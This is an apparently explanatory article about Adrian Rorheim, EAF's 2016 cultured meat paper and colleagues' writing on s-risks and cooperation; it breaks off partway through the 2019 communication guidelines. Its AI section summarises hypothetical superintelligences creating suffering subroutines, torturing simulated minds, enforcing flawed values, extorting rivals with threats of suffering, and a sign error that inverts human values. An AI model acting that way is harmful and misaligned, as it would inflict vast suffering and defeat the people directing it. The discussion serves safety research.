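# Adrian Rorheim and the Effective Altruism Foundation's work on reducing suffering

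## Who Adrian Rorheim is and what they are known to have written

Adrian Rorheim is the first author of a 2016 policy paper on cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells without raising and killing animals. At the time, Rorheim was a research associate at Sentience Politics, the animal-policy project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). EAF was a charity that worked to reduce suffering. It was part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and time. Rorheim also copy-edited a long paper on cooperation by Caspar Oesterheld, then a researcher in EAF's research group, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). Searches for Rorheim's name turn up no other writing or editing credits.

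The little public information about Rorheim's post comes from *Cultured Meat* (Rorheim, Mannino and colleagues, 2016). The paper lists Rorheim as research associate, Adriano Mannino as president of Sentience Politics, Tobias Baumann as its director of strategy, and Lucius Caviola as executive director of EAF. They argued for more funding of the technology on grounds of animal welfare, the environment and human health. Sentience Politics released the paper in May 2016 and last updated it that September. The dates Rorheim joined and left are unknown. Rorheim is listed first, and the first author has often done most of the writing, but all four signed the paper, so no sentence in it can be attributed to Rorheim alone.

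### EAF, Sentience Politics and FRI

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) began in Switzerland. Its earlier name was GBS Switzerland, according to a former adviser's biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. In its review of 2019, EAF described moving from Basel and Berlin to London and changing its focus. Its staff had once run projects in global health, farm animal welfare, wild animal welfare and community building, but by 2019 they worked mainly on the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might lead to suffering on an enormous scale. After feedback from others in the movement, they had also decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research. The cultured meat paper belongs to the earlier, broader programme.

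Sentience Politics left EAF at some point between the paper and that review, in which EAF called it a "spin-off". By the time of the review, its campaigners had collected the 100,000 signatures needed to force a Swiss national vote on factory farming. Their initiative would ban producing or importing animal products that don't meet the organic meat standards of the time. EAF noted that much of the groundwork was done while Sentience Politics was still part of the foundation.

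FRI was EAF's research arm. *Foundational Research Institute*, on the reasoning and AI discussion site LessWrong, describes it as a group affiliated with EAF that looked for cooperative ways to reduce future suffering, including that of animals and possible digital minds. At the end of 2019, EAF planned to drop both names because its staff had come to find "Foundational Research Institute" too grandiose and people kept confusing EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate organisation. The staff expected to announce a new brand in January 2020, and FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) that year. EAF's profile on the volunteering site Idealist lists CLR as its research programme.

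CLR has since also applied its new name to the earlier years, which can mislead anyone tracing who worked where. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page, Jonas Vollmer co-founded "CLR" in 2013 and Oesterheld worked there from 2016 until 2018, when the group still called itself FRI.

Caviola co-founded both EAF and its research group. Baumann went on to write about large-scale future suffering and now sits on CLR's board of trustees. Rorheim wrote the cultured meat paper with both of them and so probably knew of the ideas about future suffering, but the collaboration is no evidence of what Rorheim thought of those ideas.

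### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* defines suffering-focused ethics, a term used throughout the foundation's work, as moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most people who hold such a view also value other things, such as happiness or knowledge, and they differ over how much more weight to give suffering.

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. This wording comes from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), in which David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argue for working on such risks. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) quotes an earlier definition from the essay, which required astronomical suffering, far more than Earth has seen in its whole history. By the essay's last edit, in August 2019, the definition no longer mentioned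 Earth's past, and "significant" meant significant relative to expected future suffering.

The two definitions can classify the same event differently. A catastrophe involving a thousand times as much suffering as people and animals have experienced on Earth to date would be an s-risk under the early wording, whatever else the future holds. But if the best forecast put future suffering at a billion times Earth's past total, the catastrophe would add only one part in a million, and under the later wording it would hardly count as an s-risk.

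Althaus and Gloor further restricted the comparison to "action-relevant" suffering, the part that people's choices could change, because most of the suffering in the universe may be beyond anyone's power to affect. If the definition included a vast amount of unreachable suffering elsewhere, every preventable disaster would look negligible. The later definition suits someone deciding where to spend effort, because it measures a risk by its share of the preventable problem, but nobody can apply it without a forecast of the far future. Both definitions are still in use. DiGiovanni uses the later wording in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, while LessWrong's *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* keeps the early one.

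S-risks should also be distinguished from existential risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". LessWrong's contributors treat s-risks as a kind of existential risk, reasoning that a future full of misery is a drastic loss of potential. Althaus and Gloor thought the definition grouped together outcomes that many moral views would rank very differently. They also gave an example of an s-risk that falls outside it, an event that adds 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy individuals to a future that already contains 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones.

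That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, so civilisation has kept nearly all of its potential and no existential catastrophe has happened. But the event is still an s-risk, because 10<sup>25</sup> is over a hundred trillion times the roughly 60 billion animals that Rorheim and colleagues say industrial farms rear each year. Althaus and Gloor conceded that the event lowers potential in a weak sense, since the 10<sup>25</sup> beings could have been happy too. An extinction that ends human life without adding much suffering would be an existential risk but not an s-risk.

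### The record of authorship

The table lists the main texts on s-risks, AI and cooperation from EAF and its research group, with the cultured meat paper for comparison. Most of the authors' names come from the works themselves or from CLR's research list. Bibliography entries credit Althaus and Gloor with their essay, and Gloor with *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018). The names for Max Daniel's talk and for Kaj Sotala and Gloor's paper come from a weaker source, WordDisk's *Suffering risk*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. EAF named Jesse Clifton as primary author of the research agenda in the last row.

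| Text | Year | Authors | Known credit to Rorheim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cultured Meat* | 2016 | Rorheim, Mannino, Baumann, Caviola | First author |
| *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* | 2016, edited 2019 | Althaus, Gloor | None |
| *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* | 2017 | Oesterheld | Copy editing |
| *S-risk FAQ* | 2017 | Baumann | None |
| *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* | 2017 | Sotala, Gloor | None |
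| *S-risks: Why they are the worst existential risks* (talk) | 2017 | Daniel | None |
| *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* | 2018 | Gloor | None |
| *Robust program equilibrium* | 2018 | Oesterheld | None |
| *Risk factors for s-risks* | 2019 | Baumann | None |
| *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* | 2020 | Clifton (primary author) | None |

CLR's research list does not name Rorheim in its entries for 2016 to 2019. This is limited evidence that Rorheim did not contribute, because many entries name no individual author and at least one lists the institute instead. The list also omits acknowledgements, where Rorheim's one credit at FRI appears, and other papers may contain similar credits.

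Web searches that pair Rorheim's name with EAF, FRI, Sentience Politics or the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, found no profile, no other signed text and no archived staff page from around 2016. CLR's current team page and an older version of it don't list Rorheim, but both date from well after the name change and would not normally include someone who had left by 2020. None of the sources found shows that Rorheim held a post at FRI.

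An online bibliography lists the cultured meat paper under "Adrian Rorhein", with an n, so a search for the correct spelling will miss it. The Adrian on CLR's older team page is a different person, Adrian Hutter, an adviser with a doctorate in theoretical physics who worked in algorithmic trading and then at Google in Zurich.

### The paper that Rorheim copy-edited

Oesterheld wrote *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, which runs to about a hundred pages, and near the end thanks Rorheim for "careful copy editing". Copy editing ordinarily means correcting the language and consistency of a text that someone else has written. Oesterheld separately thanks sixteen people for discussions and comments, including Baumann and Caviola but not Rorheim.

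It starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised in 1983. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. A player who answers C gives each of the other nineteen $2, while a player who answers D gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player is $5 better off with D, so under the standard analysis each player should choose it. But if everyone answers D, each gets $5, whereas if everyone answers C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38.

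Oesterheld's version adds that the organiser picked the twenty players because they think alike about unusual problems like this one, so each player's answer is evidence about the others' answers. If each of the others answers C with probability *p* when the player answers C, and *q* when the player answers D, the expected payoffs are 38*p* for C and 38*q* + 5 for D. C is therefore better when *p* − *q* exceeds 5/38, about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called cooperation on this basis superrationality.

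Oesterheld thinks the idea has little use among people on Earth, because we usually have better evidence than our own choice about what others will do. The paper's new step is to apply it to a universe, or a set of universes, so large that it contains many reasoning beings who will never meet. Some of them think as we do but have different values. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering is left. This person can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1, or build a happy and artistic society that people with other values elsewhere would rate at 100. Far away, someone who cares about art is in the opposite situation, in a world full of interesting things and neglected misery. If the two reason alike, the first person's generosity makes the second's more likely, and both do better by their own values.

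From this Oesterheld concluded that everyone who accepts the argument should act on the same weighted sum of all the participants' values. For example, in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose the two players' values are equally common across the universe, and the first player follows Oesterheld's rule by counting the sum of both payoffs. If the opponent cooperates, that sum is 4 when the first player cooperates and 3 when they defect. If the opponent defects, it is 3 and 2. Cooperation is therefore the better choice even if the opponent has never heard of the idea. When the game repeats, though, always cooperating would invite exploitation, so Oesterheld allowed for some punishment of defectors.

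Oesterheld advised people with suffering-focused views against trying to shift society's values towards concern for suffering at the expense of, say, nature or happiness. Doing so makes it more likely that people elsewhere who care less than average about suffering will push the other way, and the efforts cancel out. Oesterheld instead recommended promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and thought the most important step might be to make sure that future AI systems reason correctly about decisions of this kind.

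Much of the argument depends on counting one's own choice as evidence of what similar players will choose. Causal decision theorists reject this because they hold that only the effects of an act should matter, and Oesterheld granted that no experiment could settle the dispute. If a player cooperates with an exact copy and wins, causal decision theorists will reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that defecting would have paid more. Hofstadter's own trial also gave the idea little support. Fourteen of the twenty friends and colleagues who took part defected, and those who cooperated mostly gave other reasons, such as not wanting to appear in print as a defector.

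The argument also depends on the distant beings existing and on their values being knowable. For their existence, Oesterheld relied on mainstream cosmology, in which a spatially infinite universe is a common model. He added that even at 50% odds, the possibility of a large universe should dominate most people's decisions, because the stakes of their choices would be far higher in one. The beings' values are harder to establish, and Oesterheld claimed to have only weak evidence about them, drawn mostly from human psychology and from how evolution and culture shape values.

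## The 2016 policy paper on cultured meat

Rorheim and colleagues wanted governments and donors to pay for research into a kind of meat that almost nobody had tasted. They thought it could greatly reduce the suffering on factory farms without requiring people to give up meat. Their argument has five steps:

1. Industrial farms rear more than 60 billion animals a year, and those animals can suffer.
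2. World demand for meat is rising, and most people will not become vegetarian in our lifetimes.
3. Cultured meat could take the place of farmed meat.
4. Lack of funding is the main barrier to making it cheaply.
5. Donors and governments should therefore fund research first, then public discussion of the technology, and eventually the marketing of products.

### The evidence for each step

The paper first describes conditions on farms. Breeders have selected broiler chickens to grow so fast that their legs can collapse, and European farmers routinely subject at least 80% of piglets to mutilations such as tail docking and castration without anaesthetic. Livestock farming also harms people. Farmers give animals low doses of antibiotics to make them grow, which encourages resistant bacteria, and the paper cites an estimate from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that livestock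 cause 14.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The FAO's newer estimate, in *Pathways towards lower emissions* (2023), is about 12%.

FAO also supplied the forecast that demand will rise 73% by 2050. The claim that plant-based substitutes won't be enough has less support. Rorheim and colleagues cite an unpublished manuscript for it and note that people in China are replacing traditional plant proteins with pork and chicken. This suggests that people buy more meat as they grow richer, but it doesn't show that they would accept cultured meat more readily than a good plant-based imitation. In one small survey, the share of people willing to try cultured meat rose from 25% to 43% once they heard about its environmental benefits. Seven in ten respondents to online polls said they would try it, but they chose to take part, and people willing to try a food once might not buy it every week.

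To make cultured meat, a technician takes a small muscle sample from a living animal with a biopsy needle and separates out the stem cells. The cells multiply in a culture medium, a sterile liquid containing sugars, amino acids, vitamins and minerals. They then fuse into muscle fibres. By 2016 two teams had publicly presented products, a hamburger and a meatball. Tasters found both meaty but lacking in fat and moisture. Nobody could yet imitate the structure of a steak or a chicken breast.

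The paper argues for the fourth step on the grounds that hardly anyone was working on these problems. It estimates that about five researchers worldwide were devoted entirely to the field and another 50 to 100 showed some interest, and it counts one specialised laboratory. The estimate came from Isha Datar and Daan Luining of New Harvest, the charity that ran the laboratory and the first organisation the paper recommends to donors. Few other people knew the field well enough to ask, and the estimate may well have been right, but the paper cites no independent source for it.

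Rorheim and colleagues reasoned that basic research in such a neglected field would be relatively easy and might speed up all later work. That is a sensible argument for spending some money on the research, but they did not estimate the chance of success or how many animals a given sum would spare. A donor therefore could not use the paper to compare cultured meat with alternatives such as a campaign for better farm standards.

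Rorheim and his co-authors wanted governments and charities to fund the early work in universities, so that the findings would be public. They named four research priorities: better cell lines, plant-based media, larger bioreactors (the tanks in which cells grow) and ways of feeding thick tissue. The third of the paper's overall priorities is marketing in the summary, but subsidies and new regulations in the conclusions. Besides New Harvest, they recommended two companies, Perfect Day and Clara Foods, that were trying to make milk and eggs without animals. They expected these foods to reach shops sooner because they contain no living cells, and to get people used to the idea of animal products made without animals. Their last recommendation was algae biofuels, because they thought a large algae industry would also produce cheap feed for the cells.

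The paper also answers animal advocates who worry that cultured meat would leave people's attitudes to animals unchanged. It argues that eating meat gives people a reason to avoid thinking clearly about animals, and that they would find it easier to care once they no longer had a daily habit to defend. This is plausible, but the paper cites no study to support it. The paper does not discuss effects beyond this change in attitudes, though some of the authors' colleagues treated factory farming as evidence about the long-term future.

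### Foetal bovine serum

In 2016 the standard culture medium contained foetal bovine serum, a blood product rich in the proteins that make cells divide. To get it, slaughterhouse workers kill a pregnant cow and drain the blood from the heart of the live foetus, without anaesthetic. Critics said cultured meat was not ethical progress as long as it depended on serum. Rorheim and colleagues agreed, and considered only meat grown in an animal-free medium ethically acceptable.

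They expected the reliance on serum to end. Laboratories used it because slaughterhouses produced plenty as a by-product, but mass production of cultured meat would need several orders of magnitude more. Researchers had already made prototype media from plants, fungi and microalgae, though these did not yet work as well. The wider biotechnology industry also had reason to find a replacement, because serum varies from batch to batch, which makes experiments hard to reproduce.

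Companies have gone a long way towards proving them right. In 2025, several announced culture media costing $0.20 a litre or less, according to the *2026 State of the Industry report* from the Good Food Institute, a charity that promotes alternatives to conventional meat. That is a fall of over 99% in a few years. Serum typically sells for hundreds of dollars a litre, so a medium costing $0.20 a litre can contain almost none.

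Results from university laboratories are less encouraging. Olenic, Baekelandt and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing hurdles in cultured meat by exploring reduced myogenesis after bovine myoblast expansion* that some serum-free media can keep cow muscle cells growing for a short time but cannot match media with serum. The two findings are compatible because a company can pick or adapt cells that do well in a cheap medium, while Olenic and colleagues used unmodified cells fresh from the animal.

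### Emissions, land and energy

The paper's main environmental figures are savings of 99% in land, 82–96% in water and 78–96% in greenhouse gases. They come from *Environmental impacts of cultured meat production* (Tuomisto and Teixeira de Mattos, 2011), a life-cycle assessment, which adds up the resources and emissions of every stage of making a product. The study modelled a hypothetical industry because there was no real one to measure. New Harvest, which had funded the study, later acknowledged the main criticism, that it was "a fairly complex thought experiment". For example, it assumed that the cells would live on an extract of cyanobacteria grown in ponds, but nobody had shown that they could.

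Rorheim and colleagues called the figures speculative, but wrote that replacing all meat with cultured meat "could reduce EU emissions by two orders of magnitude", or a hundredfold. They cited *Could cultured meat reduce environmental impact of agriculture in Europe?* (Tuomisto and Roy, 2013), which compared cultured meat with existing meat production in the 27 countries then in the EU. The hundredfold cut applies to emissions from meat production, but the policy paper presented it as a cut in the EU's total emissions.

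A 2010 European Commission study, as summarised by the food systems research platform TABLE, attributed 9.1% of EU emissions to livestock, or 12.8% with land use included. Removing every farm animal would therefore cut total emissions by about an eighth. Cultured meat would not replace cow's milk, which accounts for 29% of livestock emissions, so it could cut the EU total by roughly 9%.

Even for meat alone, a hundredfold cut is hard to reconcile with the earlier study. A hundredfold cut is a 99% reduction, which matches the predicted saving in land, but the predicted savings in greenhouse gases were 78% to 96%, or between four- and fivefold at worst and 25-fold at best. The absolute figures give even smaller ratios. According to TABLE's *Environmental Impacts of Cultured Meat Production*, the 2011 study predicted about 2 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilogram of cultured meat. The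 Commission's study put beef at 22 kg, pork at 7.5 kg and poultry at 5 kg. Beef would then emit about eleven times as much as cultured meat, but poultry only two or three times as much. These ratios are rough because the two studies used different methods, but none is close to a hundred.

Estimates of cultured meat's energy use already conflicted when the paper came out. In 2011, Tuomisto and Teixeira de Mattos had predicted that it would need 7–45% less energy than farmed meat, except poultry. In 2015, Carolyn Mattick and others predicted far higher energy use, because a factory has to heat its tanks while animals get their body heat from feed. Rorheim and colleagues reported the 2015 result but called it "far from conclusive", because it relied on assumptions about technology that did not exist. The 2011 study, whose figures they used for their main claims, also relied on such assumptions.

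The results of more recent life-cycle studies are closer to the less favourable view. They still predict that cultured meat would need much less land than farmed meat and produce much lower emissions than beef. The emission savings over pork and chicken are much smaller, and industrial energy use could be higher than for any farmed meat. Emissions therefore depend heavily on how clean the electricity is, as Rorheim and colleagues also pointed out. Researchers were still working out how to do such assessments when Tichenor Blackstone, Pavlova and colleagues proposed common rules in *Guidelines for environmental life cycle assessment of cultivated meat* (2025).

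Replacing a tonne of chicken with cultured meat spares many more animals than replacing a tonne of beef, because a cow yields far more meat than a chicken. The comparison with chicken therefore matters most for someone mainly concerned with suffering, but it is also where the climate case for cultured meat is weakest.

### Could one cell feed the world?

Rorheim and colleagues say that a single parent cell could "theoretically supply the annual global demand for meat" before it needed replacing. They cite a 2005 commentary for this and give no calculation, but the number of doublings needed is easy to estimate. World meat output in the mid-2010s was roughly 330 million tonnes a year. If a cell weighs one nanogram (a billionth of a gram), that is 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> cells. If all its descendants keep dividing, one cell becomes 2<sup>*n*</sup> cells after *n* doublings, so it would reach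 that number after about 78.

One nanogram is probably too low an estimate for the mass of a cell. Olenic and colleagues use an estimate of 2.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> cells per kilogram, or about 3.4 nanograms per cell, which lowers the number of doublings to about 76. Errors in the inputs make little difference, since even doubling the world's output would add only one doubling.

Ordinary cells don't usually divide that many times. *Cultured beef*, a review of what biopsies can yield, puts the practical limit at about 50 doublings, but notes that some cell types have exceeded it. After 50 doublings, one cell would produce about four tonnes of meat, and the world's annual supply is roughly 85 million times that amount.

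But the limit is less firm than it looks. Olenic and colleagues grew muscle cells from five foetal and five adult Belgian Blue cattle. They stopped most cultures when the cells took more than three days to double or after moving them to fresh dishes thirteen times, but let three continue. One from a foetus reached 52 doublings, and two from adult cows reached 83 and 102, with normal chromosomes. The paper's claim is therefore possible for some cells, judging only by the number of divisions.

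But the cells lose the ability to make muscle long before they stop dividing. Olenic and colleagues estimated that about 38% of adult cells could fuse into muscle fibres at the start, and that this share fell by about seven percentage points each time they moved the cells to a new dish. Beyond 25 doublings, hardly any cells fused, whether they came from foetuses or adults. The table shows how much this matters, assuming, as Olenic and colleagues do, that no cells die and that a half-gram biopsy yields 50,000 usable cells.

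| Doublings | Meat from one cell | Meat from one biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 g | 6 kg |
| 35 | 0.1 kg | 6 tonnes |
| 50 | 4 tonnes | 190,000 tonnes |

This also affects a more important claim in the paper, that cultured meat would need orders of magnitude fewer animals than farming. *Cultured beef* considers a donor that gives 20 biopsies. At 35 doublings, that animal could replace about 400 slaughtered cattle. At 25 doublings, it would provide about 120 kg of meat, less than a quarter of the 500 kg carcass of one Belgian Blue bull. Cultured meat would then not reduce the number of animals needed, although the donor would still be alive.

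Producers can avoid the limit by using cell lines that divide indefinitely. Rorheim and colleagues noted that one sample could then meet demand forever, but they thought genetically altered lines would be useful mainly in early research and that food production could do without them. They may have been too optimistic. According to *Stem Cells for Cultured Meat*, a 2026 review, no single type of cell can multiply enough, turn reliably into muscle, stay genetically stable and also satisfy regulators and consumers. Cells that no longer fuse are still edible, so a company could use them as an ingredient, but they lack the fibres and much of the protein found in meat.

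### Cultured meat since 2016

Cultured meat has since received the funding that the paper recommended, mostly from private investors. GFI counts $3.4 billion since 2016, and 142 specialised companies at the end of 2025. Yet cultured meat was still largely absent from grocery stores in February 2026, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Where countries stand on cultivated meat regulation in 2026* (2026). In the article, an expert blames scale, cost and strategy more than regulation. This suggests that lack of funding was not the only serious obstacle.

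In the paper's defence, it had asked for public research with open results, and private companies tend to keep theirs to themselves. In 2025 GFI announced that it had acquired eight cow cell lines from the former start-up SCiFi Foods and made them available through Tufts University. They were the first publicly available cow lines that can grow floating freely in a tank, and GFI thinks they could save other researchers millions of dollars. Rorheim and colleagues had listed better cell lines as a research priority nine years earlier.

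Funding has since fallen sharply. Cultured meat companies raised $139 million in 2024 and $73.9 million in 2025, and several closed. The United States cut its federal research spending, although a Chinese state company committed about $555 million to biomanufacturing, with new proteins a prominent part. Europe's science academies still make much the same request as the 2016 paper. They call for investment in research on cultured meat and other meat alternatives, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *EASAC report examines potential of meat alternatives*.

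The cost of cultured meat has fallen a long way, but probably not far enough. The paper reported a drop from €650,000 per kilogram for the 2013 hamburger to about €36,200 in 2016. It also cited a leading researcher's estimate that existing technology could reach €60 under ideal conditions. Even €60 would be far too much to compete with the cheapest meat. An interviewee in AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive* puts the cost of producing chicken at a dollar a pound "on a good day", or about $2.20 per kilogram. Cheap growth medium helps, but GFI acknowledges that reliable figures for the cost of equipment and factories are still lacking. The world's largest cultured meat plant, run by Vow in Sydney, has tanks holding 35,000 litres in total.

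The paper warned that food regulators were not ready for cultured meat. Regulators in Singapore, the United States and Australia have since allowed its sale, and seven companies have clearance to sell it. In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration wrote to Wildtype that it had no further questions about the safety of the company's cultured salmon, according to Perkins Coie's *Cultivated meat snapshot recent federal and state actions*. It was the fourth such letter for a cultured meat product.

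Rorheim and colleagues did not foresee that governments might ban cultured meat. Texas banned its manufacture, possession and distribution in June 2025, and several other states have passed similar laws. Mortazavi (2026), in *Meat Is Dead*, attributes these laws largely to economic protectionism, along with deeper cultural anxieties. The 2016 paper suggested that established meat producers might adopt the technology to improve their reputations. Some have taken an interest, and the meat distributor Pat LaFrieda now works with the cultured meat company UPSIDE Foods, but the bans show that the industry also has allies who want to keep competitors out.

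The first products also differed from those predicted in the paper. It described minced beef as the product most likely to reach shops and expressed hope that cultured meat would eventually be cheap enough for people on low incomes. Vow sells foie gras made from quail cells, partly through high-end restaurants, and a few American ones serve Wildtype's salmon. The first cultured meat in an American shop was a pork product from Mission Barns, which one Californian grocer sold for a limited time in 2025. Sales this small can have made almost no difference to the number of animals on factory farms.

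## What Rorheim's colleagues argued about s-risks, AI and cooperation

Rorheim and colleagues thought new technology could solve the problem of factory farming. In the same year, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor treated factory farming as a warning about technology. Few people want animals to suffer, yet technical progress in farming has multiplied the number of animals suffering. Althaus and Gloor concluded that good intentions would not be enough to make the long-term future good, and that more people should work on preventing s-risks.

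### Althaus and Gloor's case for working on s-risks

Althaus and Gloor compared reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets. Each ticket raises the chance that humanity will have a future, but the buyer cannot choose which future. A few possible futures are superb, many mix great happiness with serious suffering, and some are terrible. Whether a ticket is worth buying depends on how much happiness and suffering the buyer expects, and on how much happiness they think it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering (their normative exchange rate).

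Suppose we expect 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. For someone with an exchange rate of 10, the balance is 100 − 10 = 90, so reducing extinction risk is good in expectation. At a rate of 1,000, the balance is 100 − 1,000 = −900, so reducing extinction risk is not good in expectation. This calculation leaves out a great deal, including the wrong done to the people who would die. Althaus and Gloor advised people with high exchange rates to work to make bad futures less likely and to cooperate closely with those trying to prevent extinction. They did not conclude that anyone should hasten extinction.

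Some prominent effective altruists had privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor thought this far too high, because nobody has the evidence to support such an extreme forecast. They attributed it partly to wishful thinking and a natural reluctance to dwell on horrors. That may be right, but it doesn't tell us how far to lower the estimate, and people who focus on suffering may err in the other direction. Althaus and Gloor accepted that the ratio was above one, plausibly well above, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. In a discussion with readers of his 2018 essay on priorities, Gloor guessed that people should switch to preventing bad futures at an exchange rate of very roughly 100. He warned that any such number is shaky because happiness and suffering have no natural units.

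Expected happiness can also far exceed expected suffering even when the most likely outcome is bad. This would be true if there were a 1% chance of a future with 10,000 units of happiness and no suffering, and a 99% chance of one with a single unit of suffering and no happiness. Expected happiness would then be about 100 times expected suffering. Althaus and Gloor suspected that the real future is somewhat like this, with most of the expected happiness coming from a few unlikely scenarios.

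Ben West offers a good reply to their use of factory farming. He argues that people are "not evil, just lazy", a view Sotala and Gloor (2017) discuss in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. Farmers keep animals in cruel conditions because that is the most efficient way to produce meat. If growing meat from cells became more efficient, the same laziness would end the cruelty. Rorheim's paper rests on a similar hope. But on this view the animals' fate depends on which technology is cheapest, and ten years later farming animals still is. West also conceded that the desire for efficiency could lead to new suffering, for example in simulated game worlds with sentient characters.

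Althaus and Gloor admitted that any particular scenario of astronomical suffering is speculative. But they argued that only one scenario has to come true, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. If ten independent events each have a 2% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%.

But the causes are probably not independent, because several require computer programs that can suffer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that programs can suffer, and that each of the ten causes has a 10% chance of occurring if they can and none if they can't. Each cause still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one drops to 13%, and adding more causes of this kind could never raise it above 20%. If all ten always occur together, the chance of at least one is only 2%. The 2% figure for each cause is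 an illustration, since Althaus and Gloor did not estimate the probability of any cause.

Similar processes could also create happiness by accident. An indifferent AI might fill a galaxy with contented workers instead of miserable ones. Althaus and Gloor replied that anyone who gives suffering even somewhat more weight than happiness should still expect the harm to outweigh the benefit. They added that human values are complicated, so matter arranged without regard to them is more likely to become something we would abhor than something we would prize. For example, if a mind formed by chance and lasted a few seconds, many people would care if it spent them in agony but would not care much if it spent them in bliss.

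That reply works for people who share the intuition, but a classical utilitarian, who counts pleasure as good wherever it occurs, has no reason to accept it. It also covers only accidental outcomes, and people would create much of the future's happiness on purpose. Gloor later agreed that, for this reason, extremely good outcomes seem a lot more likely than extremely bad ones.

The practical argument depends less on such intuitions. Avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier than building a utopia, which requires getting almost everything right. In 2016, hardly anyone was trying to avoid them. Even someone who expects a good future could want a few people to work on the ways it might go badly wrong.

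### Sotala and Gloor on AI

Kaj Sotala and Gloor applied these ideas to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They thought it could cause s-risks in three main ways. They reprinted some of their discussion from an earlier text by Gloor.

Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI might create workers that suffer, which they call suffering subroutines. Pain evolved to guide animals' behaviour, so it may be the simplest way to do that, and an AI focused only on results might use it in its robots and programs. These workers might also feel little pleasure. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific reactions, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and relationships. An AI would have little use for positive emotions in workers meant to obey.

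Even an AI that counted suffering as bad might create it. Nick Bostrom suggested that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. A classical utilitarian AI that took this figure literally might send out robots that suffer rather than take the time to design ones that don't.

How much suffering an indifferent AI might create depends on what a program needs in order to suffer, which nobody knows. If very simple algorithms can suffer, the AI could easily create them in vast numbers, but if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, it might create few or none that suffer. The suffering of evolved minds is also weaker evidence about artificial ones than it seems, because engineers, unlike evolution, can start again from scratch. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher David Pearce's suggestion that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", moving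 between better and worse states without ever suffering.

An AI might also mistreat minds inside simulations, which Bostrom calls mind crime. It could simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them through psychological experiments and then delete them. It could rerun the evolution of life on Earth, including the suffering of wild animals, to estimate how common alien civilisations are. Sotala and Gloor also worried about developers who tell an AI to give every living person a galaxy to use as they like, because some of those people would be sadists.

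The third danger is an AI whose values are almost right. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from human history could pick up a priority like that and enforce it across the universe. Sotala and Gloor thought that a slightly flawed utopia could contain much more suffering than a future run by an AI with completely alien goals.

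Their first recommendation was general work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on human values. Since most people don't want astronomical suffering, an AI that shared their values would try to prevent it. But alignment research could make the worst outcomes more likely if it only turns an AI with alien goals into one with nearly human goals, even though complete success would make them less likely. Rorheim's colleagues also favoured avoiding arms races between developers.

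This is why Gloor had proposed fail-safe methods in 2016, which aim to make a failure of alignment as harmless as possible. Developers might give an AI a modest fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety tests. For example, the AI could try to give people more time to solve the alignment problem. A modest goal should be easier to specify than all of human values. The hard part is choosing tests that people with different values can accept, and making sure the tests trigger the fallback when they should.

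If several powerful AIs exist, giving one the fallback goal of reducing suffering could give others a reason to cause suffering as a means of extortion. A rival could threaten to create a billion suffering minds unless the AI hands over half its resources. The threat works only because the AI cares about suffering. Against an AI that doesn't care, the rival would use up resources carrying out the threat and gain nothing.

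Sotala and Gloor also discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to keep AI designs far from those that would produce the worst outcomes. If an AI contained a full description of human values, *V*, and tried to maximise it, a single sign error would make it maximise −*V*, the opposite of everything people want. Yudkowsky suggested never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that no small change could turn it into a torturer. This would also make extortion harder, but it conflicts with any approach to alignment in which the AI learns as much as possible about what people value.

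### The 2019 communication guidelines

Althaus and Gloor gave practical reasons to compromise with people who work against extinction. Both groups care about the long-term future, which most people ignore, and they are more likely to influence it together. One group can try to ensure humanity survives while the other works on what could go wrong. They added that people who are unsure which moral view is right should give some weight to each, as if the views had seats in a parliament.

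In 2019, EAF's managers tried to turn this into rules for writers. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, worried about readers who combined three beliefs:

- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- People should maximise expected value by their own lights, even against common-sense morality and the wishes of others.
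- People should take their explicit beliefs literally and act on them in unconventional ways.

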